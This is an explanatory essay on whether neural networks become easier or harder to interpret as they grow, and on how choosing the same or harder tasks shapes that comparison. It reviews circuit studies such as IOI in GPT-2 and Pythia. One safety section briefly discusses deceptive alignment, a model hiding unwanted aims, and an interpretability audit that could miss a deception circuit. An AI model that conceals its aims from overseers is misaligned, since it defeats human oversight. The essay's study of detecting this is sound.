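# Same tasks or harder tasks: how task choice affects comparisons of interpretability across model sizes

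## The question and the two ways of choosing tasks

Interpretability is the effort to understand what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, examines a network's internal computations, whereas behavioural testing looks only at inputs and outputs. Researchers don't yet know whether networks become easier or harder to understand as they grow. To study this, they first have to choose which tasks the networks will perform while being examined.

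Two language models show why this is awkward. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 117 million parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Llama-3.1 8B, from Meta, has eight billion. Both can complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Only Llama can answer a school science question by giving the letter of the right option. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measured how often four models gave the right answer on tasks of both kinds:

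| Model | Parameters | Completing the name | Question about a colour, answered by letter | Easier school science questions, answered by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 92% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 99% | 100% | 73% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2 billion | 83% | 100% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8 billion | 71% | 92% | 93% |

(The scoring counts only a model's likeliest continuation, so Llama's lower figure for names need not mean that it answers "John". Any other word is an error too.)

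To compare GPT-2 small and Llama fairly, researchers must decide which behaviour to study. They can compare the same behaviour in both models by studying how each arrives at "Mary", but this leaves out nearly everything that Llama can do and GPT-2 small cannot. Studying how Llama answers science questions would include such abilities, but GPT-2 small has nothing to compare them with.

Whether "only large models can" do a task depends on which models are compared. In the table, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small model, picks letters well. But *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that only the largest of three Google DeepMind Chinchilla models, with 70 billion parameters, could answer exam questions by letter.

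### Models, margins and circuits

Most of the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each of its stacked layers has two types of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so a head at the end of the John and Mary sentence can copy a name from the beginning. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the information at each position separately, and much of a model's factual recall seems to happen there. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input, so researchers can examine what any single component contributed.

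After its last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. The *margin* measures how strongly the model favours the right answer over the wrong one. In the example, it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, a margin of 3.56 means that "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

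That figure is GPT-2 small's average on *indirect object identification* (IOI), the task illustrated by the John and Mary sentence. Each sentence names two people, then repeats one of them as the giver of something, and the model must supply the other name. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and a short procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The task has also stayed popular for practical reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists three: the one-token answer is easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there are many earlier findings to compare with.

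Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Such a set is called a *circuit*, meaning a small part of a network that is enough to reproduce most of the network's behaviour on a given task.

The evidence that a circuit is enough comes from *ablation*, switching off or replacing the output of part of a network to see what depends on it. To test their 26 heads, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This keeps the information about grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin.

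Researchers call this property faithfulness, and Mueller and colleagues define it as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the margin, C the circuit, N the whole network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the network's margin in full, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated network. (The 87% is a simpler ratio, the circuit's margin over the network's.)

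A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, even for a simple task in a very small model. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the name, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some for which the gap reached 87% of the original margin.

The four models in the table differ in design and training data as well as in size, so a difference between any two of them may have nothing to do with size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) found, across six models, that the type of attention mechanism predicted the shape of circuits more reliably than the parameter count did. Researchers therefore prefer to compare models within a *model series*, a set of models of different sizes whose architecture, training data and training method are as similar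 as possible. The standard example is Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built for this kind of research (*Pythia*, 2023). It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public data in the same order.

Even here, which model is "larger" can depend on whether a study counts parameters or attention heads. Pythia's smallest model has 48 heads and its largest has 1,440, but its one-billion-parameter model has 128, fewer than the 144 in its 160-million-parameter model.

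### What to hold constant

A language model does too many things for researchers to reverse-engineer them all at once. The usual workflow, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes it, therefore starts with choosing one clearly defined behaviour, because a vague one would yield a mixture of circuits that is harder to interpret. This choice limits what researchers learn about a single model, and when they compare models of several sizes, it also determines what the comparison means.

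A *fixed-task comparison* studies models of different sizes on the same task, usually one that even the small models can do. It tests whether the way a larger model does the task is easier or harder to interpret than the way a smaller one does it. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia models this way in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They chose IOI and three other short tasks because the smaller models could do them.

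Such tasks are almost unavoidably easy. Mueller and colleagues point out that a mechanistic analysis means little unless the model performs the task well. A task used to compare several models can therefore be no harder than the weakest one can handle. The 70-million-parameter Pythia does not learn IOI, for example, so Tigges and colleagues left it out when they compared how the models solve the task. The wider the range of sizes, the easier the shared task will be for the largest model.

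A task's *model-relative difficulty* is how hard it is for a particular model, usually measured by that model's accuracy. In a fixed-task comparison, every model gets the same task, so model-relative difficulty falls as models grow. A *capability-matched comparison* keeps model-relative difficulty roughly constant by giving larger models harder tasks. It tests whether each model is legible at the work it is capable of.

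Matching accuracy by giving larger models harder tasks also has a drawback, because the task changes along with the model size. Suppose a small model adds two-digit numbers with 70% accuracy, a large model multiplies three-digit numbers with 70% accuracy, and the large model's circuit is five times the size. Large models may be harder to interpret, or multiplication may need a bigger circuit than addition in any model that can do it, with model size having little effect. Distinguishing between these explanations would require further experiments.

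At its extreme, matching leads to *larger-model-only tasks*, such as the science questions in the table. The larger model can do these tasks and the smaller ones cannot, so there is no small-model mechanism to compare with. Studying such a task can show whether existing methods work on an ability that the smaller models lack, but it cannot show a trend across model sizes because it covers only the larger model.

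Neither design is correct in general. The two can give opposite trends for the same models, for reasons that simple algebra explains, and a trend from one design does not answer the question the other is meant to address.

"The same task" can also mean different things. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants under a single task definition and found that a circuit discovered on one variant often fails on another. In some pairs, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant's examples. The choice of ablation can also change the task. Mueller and colleagues note that if the replacement input swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the right person over a stranger, rather than choosing the receiver over the giver. Tigges and colleagues took their replacements from sentences in which Mary does the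 giving, while Wang and colleagues used unrelated names, so their two studies of "IOI" may not isolate quite the same computation.

### Why it matters whether small successes carry over

Much of the interest in this question comes from AI safety. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that understanding a system's goals, meaning the internal mechanisms that determine its plans and actions, should help people predict its behaviour better across many settings. Lieberum and colleagues hope that seeing a model's full reasoning could expose deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide aims that its developers would not want.

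It is hard to see how a model that cannot pick one letter out of four could conceal anything in this way. If such concealment ever occurs, very probably only larger models will be capable of it, and even they may well find it difficult. Most of the successes on record involve tasks that smaller models can also do. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* that most direct circuit discovery has used models of around eight billion parameters or fewer.

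Their own experiment gives some ground for optimism. They trained a mapping from the importance of each component in a smaller model to the importance of each component in a larger one, and used it to predict the larger model's circuits. When they mapped from a one-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to a three-billion-parameter one, on tasks held out of the mapping's training, the predicted circuits averaged 0.44 on a score that summarises faithfulness over many circuit sizes. A random mapping scored 0.25, and circuits located directly in the larger model scored 0.38. The results weakened as the gap in size grew. This is fixed-task evidence, because both models did IOI, arithmetic or multiple-choice questions. It therefore bears on whether a known mechanism recurs in a bigger model, but hardly at all on abilities that the smaller model lacks.

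A wrong guess about this could do harm. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a team that reports finding no deception circuit after analysing 30% of a model's computations. A deception circuit could still be in the other 70%. Someone who had seen compact, faithful circuits on IOI at every model size might trust that report more than they should.

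### More than one meaning of "interpretable"

Studies of size and interpretability do not all measure the same thing, and Barez and colleagues complain that the metrics of different methods are incompatible. Some studies count the parts of a circuit. Others fix the circuit's size and measure what share of the behaviour it explains. A separate line of work examines the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer, rather than the model's components. This work usually measures *reliance*, or how far the final answer depends on that reasoning. Researchers can test reliance by altering the written steps and checking whether the answer changes.

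A trend in one of these measures may not appear in the others. Reliance could fall with model size while circuits stayed just as easy to find. Even circuit size can rise or fall depending on whether it is measured as a number of parts or as a share of the network. A circuit of 10 heads in the smallest Pythia model would take up about 21% of its heads, while one of 50 heads in the largest would take up about 3.5%. The second circuit gives a researcher five times as many heads to explain but lets them ignore a much larger share of the network.

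## Why the choice of task can reverse the trend

Let y(N, d) be the effort it takes to explain how a model of size N does a task of difficulty d. Effort could mean hours of work, but researchers usually count something easier to record, such as the number of components in a circuit. Unlike model-relative difficulty, d depends only on the task, so multiplying three-digit numbers has the same d for every model.

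In a fixed-task comparison d doesn't change, so the trend is simply the change in y with N, or ∂y/∂N. In a capability-matched comparison, the researcher first picks a rate of success, say 70%. Let d*(N) be the difficulty at which a model of size N succeeds at that rate. Each model then gets tasks of difficulty d*(N), and by the chain rule the trend is

dy/dN = ∂y/∂N + (∂y/∂d) × (dd*/dN)

The first term is the fixed-task trend. The second is the extra effort needed to explain a harder task, multiplied by the rate at which the matched tasks get harder as models grow. Larger models in a series can usually do harder tasks, so this rate, dd*/dN, is usually positive. If harder tasks take more effort to explain, matching makes large models look worse than a fixed task does. It reverses a falling trend when the second term is larger in magnitude than the first.

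An invented example is the formula y = 100 − 10n + 15d, where n is the number of tenfold increases in model size and d* rises by 1 with each increase. The table gives the effort for four models, with the matched tasks in bold.

| Model | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | **100** | 115 | 130 | 145 |
| n = 1 | 90 | **105** | 120 | 135 |
| n = 2 | 80 | 95 | **110** | 125 |
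| n = 3 | 70 | 85 | 100 | **115** |

Effort falls by 10 per step down a column, where all four models get the same task, but rises by 5 per step down the diagonal, where each model gets a task matched to it. Both findings are correct, but the reversal depends on the numbers. If d* rose by only 0.5 per step, matched effort would also fall, by 2.5 per step.

The formula also assumes, unrealistically, that extra size helps equally at every difficulty. If we added a term 4nd, each tenfold increase in size would cut effort by 6 on a task of difficulty 1 and raise it by 2 on a task of difficulty 3, so even two fixed-task comparisons could give opposite trends. The derivative ∂y/∂d also doesn't have to be positive. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, the larger Pythia models had more compact circuits for harder facts than for easier ones.

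Psychologists met the same problem when they compared people. According to the neural efficiency hypothesis, brighter people show less brain activity than others during the same task. But Dunst, Benedek and colleagues pointed out in *Neural efficiency as a function of task demands* (2014) that the same task is easier for brighter people. They scanned 58 adults completing number series such as 4, 8, 16, 32. A group with an average IQ of 93 got easy and medium series, and a group with an average IQ of 123 got medium and hard ones. On the medium series, the higher-IQ group solved more (68% against 48%) and showed lower activity in one brain region, the right insula. On series that were about equally hard for each group, the researchers found no significant difference in activity.

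This is weak evidence about brains, because the difference in the insula would not survive a stricter statistical correction and 58 people are too few to show that no difference exists on matched tasks. An older experiment that Dunst and colleagues describe found an outright reversal. On hard tasks tailored to each person's ability, brain metabolism rose in the brighter group and fell in the other. Still, the same logic applies directly to models.

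### Three ways to match difficulty

The simplest way is to equalise accuracy. Dunst and colleagues did this with test items that fit the Rasch model, in which the chance P of solving an item depends only on the gap between a person's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)), which rearranges to b = θ − ln(P / (1 − P))

By this formula, an item that someone solves 80% of the time is about 1.39 units easier than one they solve half the time. The easy, medium and hard series had average difficulties of −1.22, 0.18 and 1.57, so each group had one series at its 80% level and another at its 50% level. If models of different sizes fitted the same formula, with an ability θ(N) for each size, choosing a different success rate would shift d* by a constant and leave dd*/dN unchanged. Researchers would still have to check afterwards whether the success rates matched. In the scanner,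 the two groups solved 62% and 68% of the items meant for an 80% success rate, which was worse than planned but similar for both.

Models with equal accuracy can still differ a lot. One model with 70% accuracy may answer 70% of the questions correctly with high confidence, while another has low confidence on all of them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) shows that even models with near-perfect accuracy on the John and Mary task can use different mechanisms. The experiment used GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their training seed. For each model, it tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads, measuring how often replacing the heads' output with their output on a different sentence had the expected effect. The smallest subset that passed a threshold counted as the circuit. The models were between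 98.9% and 99.8% accurate, but GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the others needed two. In one language model, the circuit went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training. A difference of one head between a small model and a large one could therefore easily have nothing to do with size.

Researchers can instead equalise the margin, or the loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the correct continuation. Both reflect confidence as well as correctness. Matching on margin also suits circuit studies, because these studies measure faithfulness as a share of the margin. But a more capable model doesn't always have a larger margin. On the John and Mary task, *Architecture, Not Scale* reports average margins of 0.39, 1.37 and 0.79 for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Matching on margin would have given the hardest tasks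 to the middle model. Equal losses on two different tasks don't necessarily mean that the tasks are equally hard, because some texts have many reasonable continuations and even an ideal model would have a high loss on them.

When only the larger models can do a task, the comparison is no longer equal, and the effects of size and task can't be separated. However, an experiment by Hanna and Ameisen (2026) suggests that the smaller models may still offer something to compare. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, they gave five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. Only the largest model chose "an" reliably, and the two smallest always chose "a".

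Hanna and Ameisen still found features (patterns of activity that represent a recognisable concept) for the upcoming word in the middle models, which have four and eight billion parameters. When they made those features five times as strong on sentences the models had got wrong, the models did much better. A model that fails a task can therefore still contain part of a mechanism to study, though the smallest models seldom had even that. In a related task, models below 14 billion parameters could work out how many dogs were left in a short story problem, but then wrote "there are 1 dog". They lacked the step that makes the verb agree with the number, and a researcher who looked only at the score might have concluded that they couldn't subtract.

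### What else changes along with size or difficulty

Fixed tasks don't require anyone to define difficulty, but they have their own confounds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) shows some of them in five Pythia models on a single task. The 70-million-parameter model scored between 30% and 67%, depending on how common the input tokens were, while every larger model scored at least 92.9%. The task is surely easier for the 1.4-billion-parameter model than for the 160-million-parameter one, but because of this ceiling effect, accuracy can hardly show by how much.

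The same numbers suggest a second confound, familiarity. Models in a series share training text, but a larger model may retain more of it, including rare words and perhaps the answers themselves. It may therefore recall an answer that a smaller model has to compute. Researchers can make this confound worse by choosing familiar tasks to help their models succeed. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, deliberately chose tasks that were probably in their models' training data, because models tend to do better on those.

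Larger models also have more components than a simple task needs. A single neat mechanism could handle such a task, or it could be spread over several redundant ones, and it's hard to predict which. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the circuits kept 29% to 32% of the connections between components in the smallest model and only 2.5% to 3.2% in the largest. But the largest model's circuits probably contained several times more connections in total, because that model has eight times as many attention heads and the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Its circuits were also worse at reproducing the full model's probabilities. The divergence between circuit and model, where zero is a perfect match, rose from about 0.25 to between 0.51 and 0.65.

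For matched tasks, the main confound is the change in content, and some tasks seem more prone to it than others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested variants of the John and Mary sentences that changed such things as the syntax or the number of people. In all three models it tested, it found circuits that failed on each other's variants. It found no such failures between the arithmetic variants. Arithmetic may therefore be a better choice for raising the difficulty without changing the mechanism, although the paper tested only some of the variants a researcher might try, and longer sums could still need new steps.

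### A grid of sizes and difficulties

A matched study on its own cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of difficulty, because the two always change together. In the invented example, a researcher who saw only the diagonal would know that effort rises by 5 per step. That rise could come from effects of −10 for size and +15 for difficulty, +5 and 0, or +20 and −15, and neither more data nor more precise measurements from the diagonal could distinguish these cases.

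Testing every model on tasks at every level of difficulty separates the effect of model size from the effect of difficulty. In a grid with one row per model and one column per difficulty level, each column shows the effect of size, each row shows the effect of difficulty, and comparing columns shows whether the effect of size depends on difficulty. Researchers can also work out the matched trend for any success rate afterwards by picking the cells where each model reaches that rate. Testing just one model on tasks of graded difficulty takes much less work and is still useful, because it gives an estimate of ∂y/∂d, which determines whether the two designs will disagree. To separate difficulty from content, the grid needs more than one kind of task. It also needs several training runs per model size if the measure is as sensitive to the random seed as the count of heads is in GPT-2-sized models.

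Some cells in a grid of model size by task difficulty will stay empty, because small models by definition fail at the hard tasks. Dunst and colleagues filled only four of their six cells, since they did not give the hard series to the lower-IQ group or the easy series to the higher-IQ group. With language models, the easy tasks can readily be given to large models too. But any estimate for small models on hard tasks has to extrapolate from tasks they can do, or rely on partial mechanisms like those in the mid-sized Qwen-3 models.

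### Olah's curve

The best-known conjecture about size and interpretability mixes the two designs. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), describes a curve that Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, used to show how he expected interpretability to change with model strength. The curve starts high, with models such as linear regression, whose coefficients anyone can read. It then drops, because somewhat stronger models can't represent the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. It rises again as models get stronger and their concepts become clearer, up to roughly human-level performance. Beyond that, Olah expected concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people. He later commented that such concepts would be very useful to anyone who absorbed them, but would take more and more effort to understand.

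The main evidence for the rising part was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, seemed easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. In a review beneath the post, Daniel Filan found this unconvincing. The classifiers' concepts looked close to human ones, but he argued that it's difficult to reason about a concept with confidence without knowing how the network builds it. Hubinger thought the final decline might only reflect the limits of human readers and could disappear if they had enough help from AI.

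Olah has asked people not to take the curve too seriously. In a comment on a later forum post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he called it a vague intuition that he had drawn for a talk in about 2017, and listed the informal observations behind it. He said that a network that classifies handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer and very hard if it has one. Large convolutional networks for digits or small photographs are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet is noticeably easier than those, and InceptionV1 is easier still.

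Two comparisons in this list keep the task fixed, and they give opposite results. Adding a hidden layer to the digit classifier made it harder to understand, while going from AlexNet to InceptionV1, both of which classify photographs from the ImageNet collection, made the network easier to understand. Between these two steps, the task changed from recognising ten digits to sorting photographs into a thousand categories. Some of the rise in interpretability after the valley may therefore be due to the harder task rather than the stronger model. One of Olah's explanations is that networks that overfit, learning quirks of their training examples, may have less interpretable features, and that overfitting may be less extreme on ImageNet because it is a harder dataset.

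He also considered other explanations. Weak models may be unable to express the right concepts, which was the original idea. Larger models may have less superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. These causes may interact, since overfitting could encourage superposition. The pattern may also be specific to vision models, perhaps only to the ones he studied. He suspected a mixture of causes, and thought superposition was the main reason language models are hard to interpret.

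Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the valley exists for language. In an exchange quoted in the forum post, he pointed out that tiny image models are very hard to interpret, whereas one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. The post's author replied that this still fits the curve if one-layer transformers sit on the first peak and today's large models haven't yet crossed the valley. That is true, but the curve rules out little. Its horizontal axis has no numbers, so a defender can place almost any model wherever it fits the evidence.

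A commenter more usefully suggested changing the vertical axis to "total interpretable capabilities". Researchers may understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. In a hypothetical case where people understand 9 of a small model's 10 abilities and 100 of a large model's 1,000, the share understood falls from 90% to 10% while the total rises from 9 to 100. Another reply noted that the share could shrink towards zero even as the number of understood abilities kept growing.

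Much of this disagreement is about which tasks are compared. Nanda's remark compares everything a one-layer model does with everything a large model does, so the large model's harder tasks make it look less interpretable. The remark leaves open whether a large model is harder to interpret when it does the same tasks as the one-layer model, which a fixed-task comparison would test. The total amount that can be explained is a third quantity, and it can grow just because large models have more abilities, even if no single ability becomes easier to explain.

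### Whether simple tasks can stand in for hard ones

Researchers who favour fixed tasks expect mechanisms to recur across model sizes. If a large model does hard things by combining parts that also exist in small models, it makes sense to start by studying those parts where they are simplest. The evidence for this is mixed. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites findings that the same specialised attention heads appear in models of different sizes, but also that two models with different random starting points can learn qualitatively different circuits for modular addition (adding on a clock face). Hanna and Ameisen note a more striking resemblance between the circuits for multi-step reasoning in Gemma-2 2B and in Anthropic's far larger Claude.

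Critics of simple tasks answer that these tasks are unrepresentative because they are simple. A person can write down a procedure for the John and Mary sentences in advance and then look for it in the network, but people use neural networks mostly for problems where nobody can write one down. The critics argue that a harder task can be done in many more ways, so knowing how a model does the easy task is little help in working out which of those ways it has learned.

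A theoretical argument from neuroscience supports the opposite conclusion. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) start from the principle that, for networks of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two networks that succeed should be more alike, and they prove a version of it. Suppose a layer has w units and must use at least m of them for the network to do the task. If the activity of two networks matches at this layer and the next, up to mixing, rescaling and shifting the units, then at least a fraction m/w of the first network's units in that layer must each match a single unit in the second exactly, apart from scale. The proof relies on the bend that each unit's nonlinearity puts in its output. If the next layer uses that bend, mixing and rescaling cannot remove it, so the second network must have a unit that bends in the same place.

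The ratio m/w matters for the choice of design. Suppose a task requires 80 units in a layer. If the layer has 100 units, the theorem guarantees that 80% of them have counterparts. If it has 1,000 units, the theorem guarantees this for only 8%, and the rest could differ. Giving the wider network a harder task that needs 800 units restores the guarantee to 80%. So the theorem gives some reason to expect large models to be more alike on hard tasks that need most of their units than on easy shared tasks. This is compatible with the critics' point, because a hard task may have many possible solutions but few that fit into a network of limited size.

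However, large language models are unlikely to be minimal in the way the theory requires, and two networks can closely resemble each other while both remain unreadable to people. The theorem also compares networks on one task, whereas the fixed-task bet depends on mechanisms carrying over from easy tasks to hard ones. The Qwen-3 experiments support the critics on this point. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" by planning for the noun that would follow, but when it wrote rhyming couplets, it showed little sign of planning the line around the coming rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that such models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time. A researcher who had studied only the simpler task could reasonably, but for the most part wrongly, have expected to find the same mechanism in the couplets.

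## The same simple tasks across model sizes

The main fixed-task study of circuits in language models, by Tigges and colleagues in 2024, followed the Pythia models through training. They measured behaviour in seven models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all much smaller than the models people use today. They extracted circuits from the five smallest, up to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints in each model's training. They left out the two largest because extracting their circuits would have taken too much computation.

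Besides IOI, the John and Mary task, Tigges and colleagues used three others. In the greater-than task, a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer any two digits above 32. In subject–verb agreement, it should follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". In the gendered-pronoun task, it should refer back to Paul as "he". Researchers had already studied all four tasks in other models, which gave Tigges and colleagues clues about what to look for.

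The tasks were so easy that every model except the smallest finished training with a similar score on each. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster either. On IOI, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned about as fast as the one with 160 million, and more slowly than the models in between. Because the final scores are so close, differences in performance are unlikely to explain differences in circuit size.

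Tigges and colleagues treated each model as a network of nodes (attention heads and MLPs) joined by edges, which carry one component's output to another. Ablating each edge in turn would have been too slow, because the number of runs grows with the model. They instead used EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if an edge carried its value from a different sentence, such as one in which Mary does the giving. They then added edges in order of estimated importance and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Using the same threshold for every model makes the circuit sizes comparable, although the remaining 20% may depend on components that aren't counted.

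### One algorithm from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

For IOI, they also worked out what the heads do. The 160-million-parameter model goes through the same three stages as GPT-2 small, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. It also has copy-suppression heads, which help by lowering the score of the repeated name. In GPT-2 small, heads of this type lowered the score of the right answer.

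Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the larger models do the same. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating all the heads that could influence that step. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They also stayed stable through training, even though individual heads sometimes lost their role and others took it over. Unlike the larger models, the smallest of these models did not use duplicate-token heads.

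This is good evidence that the same kinds of head produce most of the effect at each size. It is weaker evidence that no other mechanism is involved, because a score of 50% means that heads the researchers could not classify account for half of a step's effect. If a larger model had an additional mechanism, the only sign of it in this test would be a somewhat lower score.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, reached the same conclusion with a method that doesn't require describing the algorithm. They made altered copies of each model by changing only components outside its IOI circuit. If two models use the same algorithm, the first model's internal activity should resemble the second model's about as much as it resembles that of its own altered copies. Their score is 1 when each model is equally likely to be closer to the other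 model or to its own copies, and 0 when it is always closer to its own copies. They calibrated the score on transformers they had hard-coded to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10. Transformers that sorted the list scored an average of 0.01 against those that counted.

On IOI, the averages within the Pythia and GPT-2 families were 0.73 and 0.92, while the average between the families was 0.13. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting the 160-million-parameter Pythia model is enough to understand the one with 2.8 billion. However, they used circuits from earlier studies to decide which components to alter, so their result isn't independent of those studies. The Pythia models were also trained on the same text in the same order, which could make their internal activity similar even if they don't share an algorithm.

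### Whether circuits grow with the model

Even if the algorithm stays the same, the circuit may grow with model size. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had larger circuits, with correlations between model size and the average number of nodes in the circuit of 0.72 for IOI, 0.72 for subject–verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. If effort depends on the number of parts, larger models therefore look harder to interpret on a fixed task.

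These correlations are less reliable than they look. They appear to rest on the five models from which Tigges and colleagues extracted circuits. With five data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and only the one for greater-than does. The averages also include early checkpoints, where a model can't yet do the task and its circuit means little. For IOI, the model with the fewest nodes in its circuit is the 70-million-parameter one, which never learns the task.

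A count of the nodes in a circuit also doesn't show what share of the model they make up. Tigges and colleagues plot the counts without listing them, so suppose for illustration that the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model has 30 nodes. That model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 156 nodes, so the circuit would make up 19% of them. The last column shows how many nodes a circuit in each of the other models would need to make up the same share.

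| Pythia model | Attention heads | MLPs | All nodes | Circuit with a 19% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 48 | 6 | 54 | 10 |
| 160 million | 144 | 12 | 156 | 30 |
| 410 million | 384 | 24 | 408 | 78 |
| 1.4 billion | 384 | 24 | 408 | 78 |
| 2.8 billion | 1,024 | 32 | 1,056 | 203 |

A circuit has to grow almost sevenfold between the 160-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter models to keep the same share of the model's nodes. If it only tripled, from 30 nodes to 90, its share would fall to under 9%. The share probably does fall as models grow, as the share of connections did in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

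The table also shows that the models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters have the same number of heads and MLPs. If circuits grow because the computation can be spread over more heads, these two models should have circuits of about the same size. If the parameter count itself matters, the 1.4-billion-parameter model should have the larger circuit. A correlation across all five models can't distinguish between these explanations.

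*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) gives weak evidence that circuit size depends more on a model's number of heads than on its number of parameters. It counts the heads responsible for induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, 11 of 384 heads were responsible. The one-billion-parameter model has only 128 heads, and three were responsible. The shares are similar, at 2.9% and 2.3%. However, the count of 11 came from screening every head in the model, which may have caught more heads than the method used for the larger model.

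The number of parts in a circuit can also change when the computation doesn't. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for copying the next item of a repeated sequence. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were and ran the search three times for each condition. Rare tokens gave consistently larger circuits, and even repeated runs under the same condition gave different ones. But in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most conditions was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The extra connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, one of Tigges and colleagues' four tasks, gave similar results. A moderate difference in size between two models' circuits may therefore be due more to the search than to the models.

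Even where the growth is real, the work of explaining the model may grow less than the counts do. Tigges and colleagues attribute the growth to more heads taking on the same role in larger models. Ten heads that copy the name need only one explanation, although someone still has to check that the explanation holds for each one.

Larger models did better on another measure from the same study. Their circuits changed less from one checkpoint to the next, so an analysis of a larger model should stay valid for longer as training continues. Part of this difference may come from the measure itself, which divides the number of nodes that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Replacing one node lowers the result from 1 to 0.82 in a circuit of 10 nodes, but only to 0.96 in a circuit of 50.

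Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that complex tasks that small models can't do would show different trends, because such tasks allow a greater variety of algorithms. They also caution that they studied only one model family. *Architecture, Not Scale* now gives that concern some support, as it found that circuits differed more between Pythia and Qwen2.5 than model size could explain.

### Using a small model's circuit to repair a larger model

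*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) starts with the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. It shows that GPT-2 medium, about three times as large, has the same circuit with minor differences. It then examines a task called Colored Objects. After one worked example, a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil.

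GPT-2 small did the Colored Objects task too poorly to study, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 medium. The medium model always answered with one of the three colours, but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most for the task, 25 also belonged to the IOI circuit. The main difference was in the inhibition heads, which in IOI steer the copying heads away from the wrong name. In Colored Objects, they were active but spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one.

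Merullo and colleagues therefore adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in IOI, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. Later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit.

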